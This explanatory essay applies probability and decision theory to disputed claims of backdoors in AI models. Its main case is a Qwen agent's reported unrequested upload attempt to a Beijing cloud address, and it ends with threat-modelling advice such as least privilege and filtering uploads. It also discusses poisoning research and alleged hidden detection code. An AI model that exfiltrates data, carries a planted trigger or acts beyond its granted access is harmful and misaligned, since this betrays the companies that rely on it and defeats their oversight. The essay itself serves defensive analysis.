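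In October 2018 *Bloomberg Businessweek* reported that Chinese operatives had added tiny spy chips to Supermicro's server boards, and that the boards had reached almost 30 companies, including Apple and Amazon. Apple, Amazon and Supermicro denied the report in unusual detail, and the US Department of Homeland Security said it had no reason to doubt their denials. Bloomberg has stood by its reporting, but nobody has publicly produced one of the chips.

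After eight years, the lack of physical evidence is strong evidence against the story. Suppose the story were true and each of 30 companies had a 10% chance of letting some physical evidence get out. The chance that none of them did would be 0.9^30, or about 4%. That figure is too low, because the companies aren't independent: one secret government investigation could have silenced them all. But it's still hard to see how so many companies could have had the chips without anyone outside ever seeing one.

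Selection biases this record in both directions. It includes only the backdoors that somebody exposed, and a routine security check exposed none of the three. Their exposure began with a former insider's papers, a mathematical argument and a slow login, so there are presumably others that nobody has found. People also remember a handful of famous backdoors and forget the many thousands of products in which nobody found one, as well as the accusations that came to nothing. The record is good evidence that capable people will plant a backdoor in a trusted product and wait for years, but very weak evidence of how often they do it.

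No security backdoor had been publicly documented in a major language model from China, whose developers people suspect most, when the news site Rest of World covered the question in August 2026. US officials were then citing backdoors as a reason to restrict such models (article summarised in Drecksler, 2026, *No security backdoor has been publicly documented in a major Chinese AI*). How much the lack of a documented case lowers the probability of a backdoor depends on how likely one was to have come out by now. If that chance was 20%, a prior of 2% falls only to 1.6%. If it was 80%, the prior falls to 0.4%. Crypto AG kept its backdoor secret for decades, which favours the 20% figure. But its customers had sealed machines, whereas anyone can download Qwen's weights and experiment on them.

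### How well each explanation predicts the Qwen evidence

Likelihood ratios can also compare two explanations of the same event, such as whether somebody planted the upload behaviour in Qwen3.8-Flash-Next or it is a training artefact. Each piece of evidence favours the explanation that, if true, would make that evidence more likely. The percentages below are invented, and reasonable people would choose others.

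| Evidence | Chance if somebody planted it | Chance if it was an artefact | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The address was on Alibaba Cloud in Beijing | 50% | 50% | 1 |
| The upload contained only a test string | 20% | 60% | 1/3 |
| The same prompt gave a normal answer when Cohere reran it | 50% | 100% | 1/2 |
| Check Point's replays produced many different hosts | 30% | 60% | 1/2 |
| The bucket did not exist when a reporter checked | 30% | 60% | 1/2 |
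| The model's reasoning announced no tool calls | 40% | 20% | 2 |

The Beijing address did most to make the story famous, but it may not be evidence of a backdoor at all, since an accident of training at Alibaba would also point to Beijing. A saboteur inside Alibaba might use such an address, but would also have good reason to choose a server that was harder to trace to the company.

The test string is evidence against a planted backdoor because a thief would want real data, although a careful thief might test the connection first. The normal answer on the second attempt is evidence against a reliable trigger in the prompt, but not against a backdoor that activates at random to evade testers. The gap between the model's reasoning and its action is the only evidence here that somewhat favours a planted backdoor. Other reasoning models show similar gaps, so a likelihood ratio of 2 seems generous.

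The ratios multiply to 1/12, so someone who began with even odds should now think there is about an 8% chance that somebody planted the behaviour. Even odds are probably too high a starting point, since agents often do strange things by accident.

The 1/12 shouldn't be taken too seriously, because multiplying is valid only if the pieces of evidence are independent of each other under a given explanation, and these aren't. A model that makes up addresses will produce many different hosts in Check Point's replays and will also tend to produce buckets that don't exist, so counting both facts in full partly counts the same evidence twice. Counting them as one piece of evidence gives 1/6.

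The ratios also depend on the suspect. Franzen points out that a request to a nonexistent bucket could still reach the cloud provider's infrastructure. An outsider would need a working bucket to collect anything, but Alibaba runs the cloud and might be able to read the request even if the bucket doesn't exist. The missing bucket is therefore decent evidence that an outsider didn't plant a backdoor, but much weaker evidence that Alibaba didn't.

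Other findings would have pointed strongly to a planted backdoor. If the replays had kept producing one working server, and the upload had contained real, encrypted passwords, the combined ratio could easily have been in the hundreds.

All of this is about the upload. Even if the upload was an accident, the model could still have an unrelated backdoor, which is about as likely as it was before Cohere published anything.

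### The word of an interested accuser

An accusation is also evidence. Its likelihood ratio is the chance that the accuser would make it if it were true, divided by the chance that they would make it if it were false. Suppose, for illustration, that a laboratory with no stake in the matter would report a backdoor 60% of the time if there was one and 5% of the time if there wasn't. Its report has a ratio of 12 and raises a prior of 2% to about 20%. If a competitor would report a backdoor 80% of the time if there was one and 40% of the time if there wasn't, its report has a ratio of 2 and raises the same prior to only about 4%. An accusation from someone with a stake in the matter is weaker evidence, and it is no evidence at all if they would have made it whether or not there was a backdoor.

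Cohere's opinion of a rival's model should be trusted less because of its interest as a competitor, but this applies much less to the record it released, which outsiders can check against the weights. That interest matters most in Cohere's choice of what to test and publish. A company that runs a rival's model through hundreds of thousands of calls and publishes the strangest one will have something alarming to show for almost any model. The missing comparison with other models matters because it would help show how likely a result this strange is in a clean model after the same amount of searching.

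Alibaba has been on the other side of such a dispute. Tom's Hardware's *Alibaba bans Anthropic's Claude Code after an alleged hidden China-detection backdoor* reports that the company barred its employees from using Claude Code for work from 10 July 2026, after security researchers alleged that it contained hidden code to detect whether users were in China or worked for Chinese AI laboratories. A ban is somewhat better evidence of sincere belief than a press release, because the company gives up a useful tool. But Alibaba told its staff to switch to its own product, Qoder, and Techzine notes that Anthropic had recently accused Alibaba of harvesting Claude's answers on a massive scale to train its own AI. Alibaba therefore had other motives for a ban, and might well have acted on a doubtful allegation. The allegation can be checked without relying on Alibaba, since it started with a post on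 Reddit and engineers can examine the program themselves.

A bare denial also has a likelihood ratio close to 1, because a developer would deny planting a backdoor whether or not it had. The denials in the Supermicro case were stronger evidence because they were specific and because Apple and Amazon are listed companies, which can get into serious legal trouble for misleading their shareholders. Outsiders would learn almost nothing if Alibaba said only that Qwen was safe. Letting them search its training logs for the bucket's name would be stronger evidence, because a guilty company would be much less willing to do so.

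### Russell's teapot

In a 1952 essay about religious belief, the philosopher Bertrand Russell imagined claiming that a china teapot, too small for any telescope to see, orbits the sun between Earth and Mars. Nobody could disprove this, but he thought it would be absurd to say that people therefore had no right to doubt it. In his view, the burden of proof is on the person who makes such a claim, not on sceptics.

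This is a good answer to anyone who treats the lack of a disproof as a reason to believe in a backdoor. But it doesn't show that every claim without a disproof is equally silly, as people sometimes suggest. Another philosopher, Alvin Plantinga, objected that we have plenty of evidence against the teapot, since it could be there only if somebody had launched it, and we would probably have heard about that. The teapot seems absurd because its prior probability is tiny, not because nobody can disprove it.

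The prior probability that a model has a backdoor is low, but not as tiny as the probability that Russell's teapot is orbiting the sun. There are known methods for planting a backdoor and people who would benefit from one, and Souly and colleagues showed that a simple version takes only a few hundred poisoned training documents. It is therefore reasonable to wonder whether a model has one.

The burden of proof is separate from probability. It determines who loses when the evidence is inconclusive. A criminal court acquits a defendant who is 70% likely to be guilty, so an acquittal doesn't mean the defendant is probably innocent. Anyone who publicly accuses Alibaba of sabotage should have to support the accusation, but a bank choosing a model isn't accusing anybody. If enough is at stake, the bank can reasonably act on a 2% chance of a backdoor, even if it could never prove there is one.

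### A range instead of a number

Some people will say that the 2% was made up and that no calculation can improve on it. The economist John Maynard Keynes took a similar view of some predictions, writing in 1937 that there was no scientific basis for calculating the probability of a European war, or of a given price of copper in twenty years' time.

One response is to replace each of the three guesses behind the 2% with a range. A pessimist might put the chance that somebody wants a backdoor at 80%, the chance that they try at 30%, and the chance that they succeed at 80%. Multiplying these gives about 19%. An optimist who chose 20%, 2% and 20% would get 0.08%. Bayes' rule applies to each end separately. If scanners miss 30% of backdoors, a clean result lowers the range from 0.08%–19% to about 0.02%–7%. The two still disagree enormously, but both now think a backdoor is much less likely.

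The share of backdoors that the scan would miss is also a guess. If it could be anywhere from 10% to 80%, the probability of a backdoor after a clean scan ranges from about 0.01% to 16%. With the most pessimistic values for both the prior probability and the share missed, a clean scan lowers the probability only from 19% to 16%.

A person who expresses total ignorance about a backdoor as a probability range from 0% to 100% can never learn anything from imperfect evidence, because the range always includes starting probabilities so close to 100% that the evidence barely lowers them. So even people who prefer a range to a single probability have to give an argument for excluding the extremes.

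The philosopher Adam Elga raised another objection to using a range of probabilities in 2010, and it applies to any claim, including one about a backdoor. Suppose someone will offer you two bets, one right after the other. On the first, you lose $10 if the model has a backdoor and win $15 if it doesn't. The second is the reverse, so taking both guarantees a profit of $5. Anyone with a single probability will accept at least one bet, because the first is favourable below 60% and the second above 40%. Someone whose range runs from 10% to 80% can justify refusing each bet, and so miss the guaranteed profit. Defenders of ranges reply that a sensible person who knows both bets are coming would consider them together. That seems fair, but it means that a range, unlike a single number, needs an extra rule before it can guide a decision.

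I would still rather a security team wrote down a range than an unsupported single figure, because the range shows where the disagreement comes from.

In this example, the optimist and the pessimist differ by a factor of 15 on how likely it is that anybody would try to plant a backdoor, but by only four on each of the other guesses. Even a perfect scan of the visible 70% would only cut the odds of a backdoor to just under a third. Evidence about attempts, such as a leaked document, a prosecution or testimony from someone who worked on the training data, could therefore do more to settle their disagreement than a better scanner could.

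## Whether a threat that cannot be ruled out should be assumed

Some people would skip the arithmetic. If nobody can show that a model has no backdoor, and a backdoor could be disastrous, they think a company should treat the model as though it had one. Written out in steps, the argument is:

1. Nobody can rule out a backdoor in this model.
2. A backdoor in it could do grave harm.
3. People should treat a grave harm as real if nobody can rule it out.
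4. Therefore, people should treat this model as backdoored.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject a premise. Premise 1 is true of any large language model that accepts free text. Premise 2 depends on how people use the model. The cooking assistant can't do much worse than spoil a meal, but an agent that makes payments for a bank could ruin the bank. In a case like the bank's, the first two premises hold, so whether the argument succeeds depends on premise 3, the assume-the-worst rule.

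### Why companies avoid Chinese models

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who works on the OLMo open models, described a similar worry in May 2025. He writes in Interconnects' *What people get wrong about the leading Chinese open models* that far more companies than people realise can't use Qwen or DeepSeek, even on their own machines, because the models are Chinese. He admits this is hearsay, since it's hard to document companies not doing something. These companies let their staff experiment with the models but hesitate to build products on them, which may help explain why Chinese models are still downloaded so often.

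Lambert asks why anyone would avoid a model's weights, which are a list of numbers, when there is no evidence of tampering. His answer is "A lack of proof." The companies worry about what the models write, such as code with hidden security flaws, and about agents that run code on company systems. Lambert says that without the training data, nobody can fully convince them that the models are safe. Willison (2025), in a short post of the same title, agrees that having the weights isn't enough to prove that a model couldn't add backdoors to the code it generates.

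Neither of them endorses the assume-the-worst rule. Lambert thinks the models of the time were very likely safe, and he used to sympathise with someone who compared avoiding them to refusing to use a Chinese pen. He came to think the decision can make sense for a large IT department that can't eliminate the risk and expects it to grow as AI becomes more important in geopolitics. (He also says openly that the gap is an opportunity for OLMo.)

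This argument is better than the four-step one because it is based on the expectation that the risk will grow, but it supports a different conclusion. A file that a company has already downloaded doesn't become more dangerous when relations between governments get worse, though the next version might be. The argument is therefore a reason not to depend on a supplier whose future releases the company may have to refuse, rather than a reason to assume that the current release has a backdoor.

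Lambert also mentions that people often regard retrained versions such as R1 1776, Perplexity's less censored version of DeepSeek-R1, as good enough. This is odd if they are worried about a hidden trigger, because teaching a model to answer questions about Chinese politics doesn't show that a trigger has gone, and Perplexity could have planted one too. People who accept R1 1776 but refuse the original are probably worried about censorship or reputation. Those concerns are reasonable, but they have little to do with whether anyone can disprove a backdoor.

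### Maximin

Philosophers and economists have a more careful version of the assume-the-worst rule, called maximin, which picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, quotes an example from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner. One option brings either $100 or a bullet, and the other brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Someone who knows nothing about the chances would be wise to choose the second option.

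Maximin looks much worse when we know something about the probabilities. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* compares an option worth 7 or 6 with one worth 15 or 5. Maximin picks the first option because its worst case is slightly better. If each option has a 99% chance of yielding its higher value, that choice gives an average of about 7 instead of about 15.

The rule can also be very expensive. Suppose a bank would lose $10 million if its model had a backdoor, and could buy a replacement that was certain not to have one. The table shows the most the bank should pay for the replacement under different rules. The percentages are the earlier 2% and the two ends of the range around it.

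| How the bank decides | Most it would pay |
|---|---|
| Maximin | $10 million |
| Minimax regret | $5 million |
| Expected loss, with a 19% chance of a backdoor | $1.9 million |
| Expected loss, with a 2% chance | $200,000 |
| Expected loss, with a 0.08% chance | $8,000 |

Under minimax regret, the bank chooses the option with the smallest worst-case regret, where regret is how much worse off the bank ends up than if it had made the best choice. If it keeps a backdoored model, its regret is $10 million minus the price of a replacement. If it replaces a clean model, its regret is the price of the replacement. The two are equal at a price of $5 million, so under this rule the bank replaces the model if the price is lower than that.

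Neither maximin nor minimax regret uses a probability. But in this example, a bank that follows maximin pays as much as if it were certain of a backdoor, and a bank that follows minimax regret pays as much as if it thought the chance was 50%. People often choose such rules because any probability would be a guess, but they then act as if they had guessed a much higher probability than they otherwise would.

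Sunstein warns against reading too much into calculations like this. He says someone could work out probabilities from the choices of his two Labradors, but that doesn't mean the dogs never face real uncertainty. This is fair. The bank that pays $10 million may believe nothing in particular about its model, though it has still spent the money.

Sunstein also defends maximin against economists who say that only someone with an infinite fear of risk would follow it. He replies that they assume people can assign probabilities, and that when nobody can, preferring the safer option needn't reflect such a fear. But he accepts that the objection can hold when people can put limits on the probability, and that complete ignorance is rare. Anyone who can defend an upper limit of even 20% on the chance of a backdoor is no longer in the situation maximin was designed for.

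### The conditions for following it

Gardiner doesn't recommend maximin in general. He accepts it under four conditions, three of which come from the political philosopher John Rawls:

- Nobody has reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
- The people deciding care little about what they could gain beyond the minimum that maximin guarantees.
- The options that maximin rejects could have unacceptable outcomes.
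- The threats under consideration are realistic.

A bank might meet all four if it had two equally good models and specific reasons to distrust the supplier of one. The publisher of the cooking assistant wouldn't, because praise for turnips is an acceptable outcome. A hospital that could afford only a free Chinese model wouldn't either, because it would lose a great deal by giving the model up.

In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, Steel states Gardiner's conditions slightly differently, including one that the precaution must be certain to prevent the catastrophe. Replacing Qwen doesn't meet this condition, since nobody can rule out a backdoor in the replacement. Taking away the agent's power to make payments comes much closer, whichever model the agent uses. On Steel's reading, Gardiner's principle therefore gives more support to restricting what any model can do than to banning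 a particular model.

Critics argue that the conditions make the principle trivial. If people can avoid a possible catastrophe for $1, Sunstein says, they might as well pay the dollar. Steel adds that many decision rules lead to the same choice in such easy cases, so these cases don't show which rule to follow when precautions are expensive.

*The Argument from Catastrophe in Climate Change* (Steigleder, Graf Keyserlingk and Richter, 2024) objects that real decisions seldom resemble the one Rawls had in mind, where a single decision-maker chooses irrevocably between two well-defined options. None of these conditions holds in climate policy. A company's choice of AI model is closer to Rawls's case, because one organisation is choosing between products it can name, but the choice isn't irrevocable. The company can replace the model next month, although it can't get back files that somebody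 has already stolen.

Sunstein (2020), in *Maximin*, calls the maximin rule "a terrible idea" for regulatory policy in general, though he allows exceptions. One is when the worst case is so bad that preventing it is worthwhile despite its low probability, but weighing harm by probability already justifies the precaution in that case. When nobody has probabilities, he suggests in his later paper asking how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and what people would lose by avoiding it. A security team can often answer both questions without knowing whether its model has a backdoor.

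### An adversary who looks for the worst case

Security specialists have reason to assume the worst because, unlike with the weather, somebody may be trying to cause it. Herley quotes a textbook principle that defenders must expect an intruder to use "any available means of penetration". He also quotes a definition that requires a secure system to withstand all possible attacks, including those its defenders don't know about. The reasoning is that if attacks cost almost nothing, every attack that can happen will happen.

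This principle is a reason to plan for a backdoor being triggered at the worst time, since whoever holds the trigger can wait for the most damaging moment. It doesn't make it more likely that a backdoor exists. Whether Alibaba's published weights contain one was fixed when they were published. An attacker who later learns that a bank has chosen Qwen can't add a backdoor to the bank's copy without breaking in and replacing the file.

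Over time, though, attackers can respond to a model's popularity. If thousands of banks adopt the same model, attackers have more reason to corrupt its next version. This should raise the estimated risk for future versions of any popular model, including American ones.

Attackers also have limited time and money. The textbook calls its principle the "Principle of Easiest Penetration", and planting a backdoor in a language model is rarely the easiest way to rob one bank, because sending fake emails to the staff costs less. A backdoor makes more sense for someone who wants access to thousands of companies at once, such as an intelligence service.

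The essay *Knightian uncertainty* describes an imaginary agent, Paranoid Perry, who assumes that an adversary decides the outcome whenever the odds are unknown. Perry will still take enormous gambles when the odds are known. A bank run by Perry might refuse to use Qwen because nobody knows the chance of a backdoor, then bet its reserves on a slightly favourable coin toss. A bank that wants to limit its losses should care about large losses whether or not the odds are known.

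### The precautionary principle

The precautionary principle comes from environmental policy and has many versions. In the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments agreed not to use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. The 1998 Wingspread statement, by a group of scientists, lawyers and others, calls for precautions even if science has not fully established cause and effect, and puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes an activity.

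The Rio Declaration's version of the precautionary principle is sensible advice about backdoors. A security team shouldn't reject a cheap safeguard just because nobody has proved that the model needs one. But adopting a safeguard is very different from treating the model as backdoored. Even putting the burden of proof on the model's supporters needn't mean requiring absolute certainty, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the belief that it does as a common misconception. The supporters have to show that the model is safe to some agreed standard.

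Steel describes a dilemma that critics pose for the precautionary principle. If the principle means only that uncertainty doesn't excuse inaction, no reasonable person disagrees. If it requires precautions against every plausible and serious hazard, it often rules out those precautions too, because they could also do serious harm.

Turner and Hartzell (2004), in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle*, report that the philosopher Neil Manson compares acting on a mere possibility to Pascal's wager. Pascal recommended believing in God partly because unbelief might lead to eternal suffering. Critics replied that God might instead reward people who follow the evidence and punish those who believe as a form of insurance. Manson says that any precaution might likewise cause the catastrophe.

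If the bank replaces Qwen, the replacement might be the model with the backdoor. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, concludes that the strong version of the precautionary principle is paralysing because it forbids every option, including doing nothing. Under that version, the bank couldn't keep Qwen or switch to Llama, and it couldn't go back to having people do the work, since nobody can rule out a disloyal employee.

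Defenders of the precautionary principle answer that Sunstein is attacking a version few people hold. Most versions apply only to severe dangers, and the harms of acting and not acting are usually unequal. According to Hopster, scholars seem to agree that precaution is warranted only when the threat is a realistic possibility.

This answer rescues the precautionary principle but not the assume-the-worst rule. To argue that a backdoor in Qwen is more realistic than one in its replacement, the bank needs evidence about who could have planted each one and why. It is then estimating how likely they are, however roughly. If the chance of a backdoor is *p* in the current model and *q* in the replacement, and either backdoor would cause a loss of *L*, the most that switching is worth is

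*(p − q) × L*

If the possible loss is $10 million, and its chance is 2% with the current model and 1.5% with the replacement, switching is worth $50,000. The $200,000 in the table applies only if the replacement is certain to have no backdoor.

Turner and Hartzell also see a difficulty in deciding how much evidence makes a threat realistic. If the standard is too low, almost any threat qualifies, and if it's too high, the principle no longer applies to the uncertain cases it was meant for.

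Steel doesn't think a fixed minimum of evidence can solve the problem, because the evidence that the precaution is itself dangerous may also meet that minimum. He proposes two other tests, consistency and efficiency. A precaution passes the consistency test if the version of the principle used to recommend it doesn't also recommend against it. The efficiency test then selects the least costly of the precautions that pass the first test.

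Suppose the bank's rule is "If a model might have a backdoor, use another one." This rule fails the consistency test because the other model might have a backdoor too. The rule "If a model has attempted an upload that nobody asked for, block its uploads" does much better, at least for an agent that doesn't need to upload anything, because there's no comparable evidence that blocking uploads does harm. If blocking uploads protects the bank as well as banning the model would, the efficiency test favours blocking. The bank can decide this without knowing whether somebody planted the behaviour.

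### Worst-case thinking and the one percent doctrine

People who assume the worst often focus on how bad an outcome would be and forget to ask how likely it is, which Sunstein calls probability neglect. Schneier (2010), in *Worst-Case Thinking Makes Us Nuts, Not Safe*, borrows the term "possibilistic thinking" for speculating about what could go wrong when nobody knows what is likely to go wrong.

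Schneier argues that people who engage in worst-case thinking count only the risks of an action, demand proof that the worst case is impossible, and focus on what they don't know. Worst-case thinking can also support opposite conclusions. For example, it can support grounding flights near volcanic ash, because a plane might crash and kill its passengers, but also allowing them, because transplant patients might die if their organs don't arrive.

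Schneier is a little too critical of imagining worst cases. A bank that never considers what a hostile agent could do with its payment system probably won't think to restrict the agent's access. The mistake is to base a budget directly on a list of worst cases. Schneier also says that whoever proposes a change should have to justify it, but this doesn't help much here, because a bank that already uses Qwen would have to justify dropping it, while a bank that doesn't would have to justify adopting it.

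Dick Cheney, the US vice-president under George W. Bush, made a well-known case for acting on a slim chance. In PBS's *The One Percent Doctrine*, the journalist Ron Suskind recounts that Cheney was briefed on whether Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaeda to get a nuclear weapon. Cheney said that if there was a 1% chance of this, "we have to treat it as a certainty, in terms of our response".

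Cheney's doctrine requires at least a 1% chance that a threat is real, which is more than the assume-the-worst rule requires, but it can still waste a great deal of money. Suppose a precaution costs $5 million and would prevent a $100 million loss. It is well worth buying if the loss is certain, but if the loss has a 1% chance, the precaution costs five times the expected loss of $1 million. A government that took such precautions against 100 threats like this would spend $500 million and could expect to prevent one $100 million loss.

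A nuclear attack would be so terrible that a 1% chance of one justifies very expensive precautions. People can reach that conclusion by multiplying the harm by its probability. If they treated the 1% chance as a certainty instead, they would add only precautions that cost more than the harm they could be expected to prevent.

Washington Monthly's *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006) points out that nearly anything has a 1% chance of happening, and that the Bush administration didn't treat every such threat as certain. Because the doctrine gave officials no way to choose among threats, the article argues that the doctrine's real use was to justify ignoring unwelcome analysis. The American Prospect's *Doctrinal Errors* objects that the doctrine separates analysis from action and makes mere suspicion the standard. A company that assumes the worst about Qwen but not about its email software isn't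 following the assume-the-worst rule either, and should give its actual reason for singling out Qwen.

Steel illustrates his consistency test with the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The precautionary principle couldn't justify a preemptive war if every version of the principle that recommended the war would also recommend against it. An invasion is a precaution that could also lead to catastrophe in many ways.

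### Pascal's mugging

Someone can reject the one percent doctrine, multiply every harm by its probability, and still end up assuming the worst. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky described this problem in 2007 and called it Pascal's mugging. In a later version by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Pascal for his wallet and promises him a much larger reward the next day. Pascal thinks the mugger is extremely unlikely to keep his word, so the mugger raises the reward until handing over the wallet looks worthwhile.

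The publisher of the cooking assistant could face the same trick. A stranger writes that the blue kettle is part of a plot to destroy a year of the world's economic output, and that a $1,000 filter would prevent it. The publisher puts the chance that this is true at one in a billion. The world produces more than $100 trillion a year, so the expected loss is over $100,000, and the filter looks worth buying. If the publisher lowers the estimate to one in a trillion, the stranger can reply that the plot would destroy a thousand years of output, which brings the expected loss back to over $100,000.

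One response is that claims of greater harm should be less believable. Destroying a thousand years of output is harder than destroying one year's, and the stranger has a reason to exaggerate. If making the claimed harm ten times larger always makes the claim at least ten times less likely, the stranger gains nothing by exaggerating. This seems roughly true of strangers selling filters, but nobody has shown that probabilities always fall this fast.

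Another response is to ignore any chance below some limit. This rules out the stranger's threat, but many small risks can add up. A company that ignored 1,000 unrelated threats, each with a chance of one in 10,000, would have about a 10% chance of suffering at least one of them. Manson's reply also applies, since buying the filter might set off the plot. Companies have a simpler defence that governments lack, since a company can't lose more than everything it has.

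The risk of a backdoor can be the ordinary kind that people buy insurance against, such as a 2% chance of losing $10 million. The argument for worrying becomes suspect when someone answers doubts about the odds by describing a bigger disaster, as in Pascal's mugging.

### Ignoring a claim because nobody has proved it

Ignoring a possible backdoor because nobody has proved it exists is as unjustified as assuming there is one because nobody has ruled it out. Both a lack of proof and a failure to rule out a backdoor apply to Qwen, Llama and almost every other large model. If each were enough to settle the matter, companies would have to treat the same model as both safe and dangerous.

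Asbestos is the standard example of the danger of waiting for proof. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, regulators often disregarded possible harms for lack of scientific proof, and by the time science had established the link between asbestos and lung disease, it was often too late to prevent severe damage. Reducing Suffering's *Precautionary Principle vs. Expected Values* says that assuming no harm can be as shortsighted as assuming great harm.

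However, there was evidence against asbestos before there was proof. People who cite asbestos in favour of banning a model should be able to point to some evidence too. Cohere's record of the upload attempt is evidence that agents need restrictions. It would be a mistake to ignore that record just because Cohere couldn't show that anyone had planted the behaviour.

The standard of proof also affects how much people find out. If everyone treats a model as safe until someone proves otherwise, its developer has little reason to look for problems. The legal scholar Alessandra Arcuri makes this point about regulation, where companies may deliberately avoid gathering information. The developer also has little reason to help critics if no evidence could ever satisfy them.

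### Believing, taking precautions and accusing

"Treating a model as backdoored" could mean believing that it has a backdoor, taking precautions in case it does, or accusing someone of planting one. Evidence that justifies one of these may not justify another.

Belief should depend only on how likely the backdoor is. A bank that puts the chance at 2% believes that its model probably has no backdoor, and this doesn't change if the bank learns that a backdoor would cost twice as much as it thought. Some philosophers have suggested that regulators should give more weight to evidence of danger than to evidence of safety. Critics reply that this would distort regulators' view of the world and do more harm than good in the long run.

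Precautions don't require that kind of distortion. When toxicologists set a safe dose for people, they usually take a level that was acceptable in animal experiments and divide it by 100. They don't have to believe that people are 100 times as sensitive as rats to adopt this assumption until they have better information. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against mistaking such an assumption for a judgement about the substance. A bank can likewise design its systems as if every agent might turn hostile, while believing that hardly any will.

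Whether a precaution is worth taking depends on how likely a backdoor is, how much harm it could do, and how burdensome the precaution is. Blocking an agent's unnecessary uploads may be worthwhile even if a backdoor is very unlikely, but abandoning a model that a hospital relies on is justified only if a backdoor is much more likely.

An accusation requires more evidence than a precaution does, because a false accusation harms an innocent developer and its employees. Someone who publicly accused the developer of every model with a 2% chance of a deliberate backdoor would be wrong 49 times out of 50. An accuser should at least think the charge is more likely true than not, and should be much more confident than that before alleging sabotage. The accuser also needs evidence about who planted the backdoor, which a bank doesn't need in order to block uploads.

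The more harm a backdoor could do, the less probable it has to be before a precaution is worthwhile. But a more serious accusation needs stronger evidence, because it does more damage to a developer who is innocent. The evidence about Qwen's upload attempt is a good reason to restrict the model's network access, but it is nowhere near enough to accuse Alibaba of sabotage.

A precaution against a threat can be mistaken for evidence that the threat is real. Sunstein quotes Keynes on how people who distrust their own judgement fall back on what everyone else seems to think. If one bank stops using Qwen as a precaution and nine others copy it, an observer may conclude that ten banks have found something wrong with the model, when perhaps none has. A bank can reduce this risk by saying what its decision is based on. It can also forbid all agents from uploading files without approval, which doesn't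 imply that any particular model is compromised. If it instead announces that it is dropping Qwen "because of backdoors", it is telling its customers that the backdoors exist.

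## How to set a threat model when the claim stays open

A company can decide what to let a model do without knowing whether the model has a backdoor. It can base the decision on a threat model, a written statement of what it wants to protect, from whom, and which risks it accepts.

A hypothetical electricity company has downloaded one open-weight model and uses it for three jobs. Office staff chat with it on a computer with no network connection. Programmers use it as a coding agent that can run commands and reach the internet. Control room engineers ask it which power lines they can safely switch off for repairs. Someone claims that the model has a backdoor, and no one can disprove the claim.

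### The steps of a threat model

Souppaya and Scarfone (2016), in *Guide to Data-Centric System Threat Modeling*, describe threat modelling as a kind of risk assessment that looks at both attack and defence for particular data. They wanted organisations to stop relying only on general "best practice", a reliance Herley also criticises. Their guide is still a draft after ten years, but there is plenty of other guidance. NIST's worked example about genetic data is based on four questions: what the team is working on, what could go wrong, what to do about it, and whether the team did a good job. The British Government Security Group's *Performing threat modelling* describes a similar process, carried out in a series of workshops.

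The electricity company would start with its assets, such as its source code, its customers' records, the passwords to its control systems and a steady supply of power. The team would then draw a diagram of the system's parts and mark where one part has to trust another.

The threat model then lists the adversaries and their abilities. The model's developer could have trained almost anything into it. A stranger who poisoned some web pages could probably have planted only a crude backdoor, and a criminal might have altered the copy that the company downloaded. The Government Security Group also includes unintended failures, which matter here because a training accident can do the same damage as a backdoor.

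The team then works out the paths to harm. One method is to draw an attack tree, a diagram of everything an attacker would need to achieve. To steal the company's source code through a backdoor in the coding agent, a thief needs all of these to be true:

- The model has the backdoor.
- The trigger reaches the model.
- The agent can read the source code.
- The agent can send the code somewhere the thief can collect it.

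The company controls what the agent can read and where the agent can send things, and cutting off either one prevents the theft. The company can't find out whether the model has the backdoor, and it can't do much to keep an unknown trigger away from an agent that reads web pages.

For each threat, the team lists possible controls with their costs and drawbacks. The Government Security Group gives the example of a filter against floods of malicious web traffic. The filter costs almost nothing extra but may occasionally turn away a legitimate visitor.

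Some risk always remains, and Government Security Group's *Responding to and mitigating security risks* gives four options for dealing with it. The electricity company could treat the risk by restricting the agent, tolerate it, terminate it by giving up the agent, or transfer it through a contract that makes a supplier pay for any damage. Transferring the risk doesn't make the damage less likely, and a model that is free to download rarely comes with such a contract.

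### Why intent matters less than access

The dispute over Qwen's blocked upload was mostly about whether somebody had planted the behaviour. Cornelißen argues that this hardly matters to a company running the model, because an agent with a command line should be able to reach only approved upload destinations. A backdoor, a training artefact or hostile instructions on a web page could all cause the same upload, and one filter can block it whatever the cause.

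Official advice on agents is similar. In May 2026, six agencies from Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). The guidance compares a compromised agent to a disloyal employee, who can use legitimate access to steal data while appearing to work normally. It recommends that organisations plan for agents to behave unexpectedly and put containment and the ability to undo mistakes ahead of efficiency. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) repeated in July that organisations shouldn't assume agents will always behave as intended.

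The UK government's voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) asks developers to tell customers about any threat they can't resolve, so that customers can include it in their own threat models. This helps when the developer is honest, but a developer who had planted a backdoor would keep quiet, so the customer's plan can't depend on being told.

Intent still matters for some decisions. A developer can fix an accident in the next version, but a saboteur may try again, so a company choosing a supplier for the next five years should care whether the behavior was deliberate. Wes points out that replacing a model and tightening its permissions require different evidence. The recorded upload attempt is enough to justify blocking uploads, but dropping the model because of sabotage would need some evidence of sabotage.

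A saboteur will also look for ways around controls that stop most accidents. For example, if the agent has permission to publish to a public code-hosting site, a planted behaviour could send stolen files there, past a filter that stops nearly every accidental upload.

### Assume breach, least privilege and zero trust

Security teams apply a principle called "assume breach" to components they can't vouch for. *Zero Trust Implementation Guidelines*, from the US National Security Agency, describes it as the assumption that a breach is inevitable or has probably already happened.

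This differs in practice from the similar-sounding rule of treating any model as backdoored unless someone can prove otherwise. It applies to every component, including the company's own software and staff accounts, so it gives no reason to single out a Chinese model. It also leads the company to limit what each component can access rather than ban it.

The most important of these limits is least privilege, which means giving a person or program only the access that the task requires. An agent that fixes the billing software needs to read that software, but not the customers' bank details or the control-room passwords.

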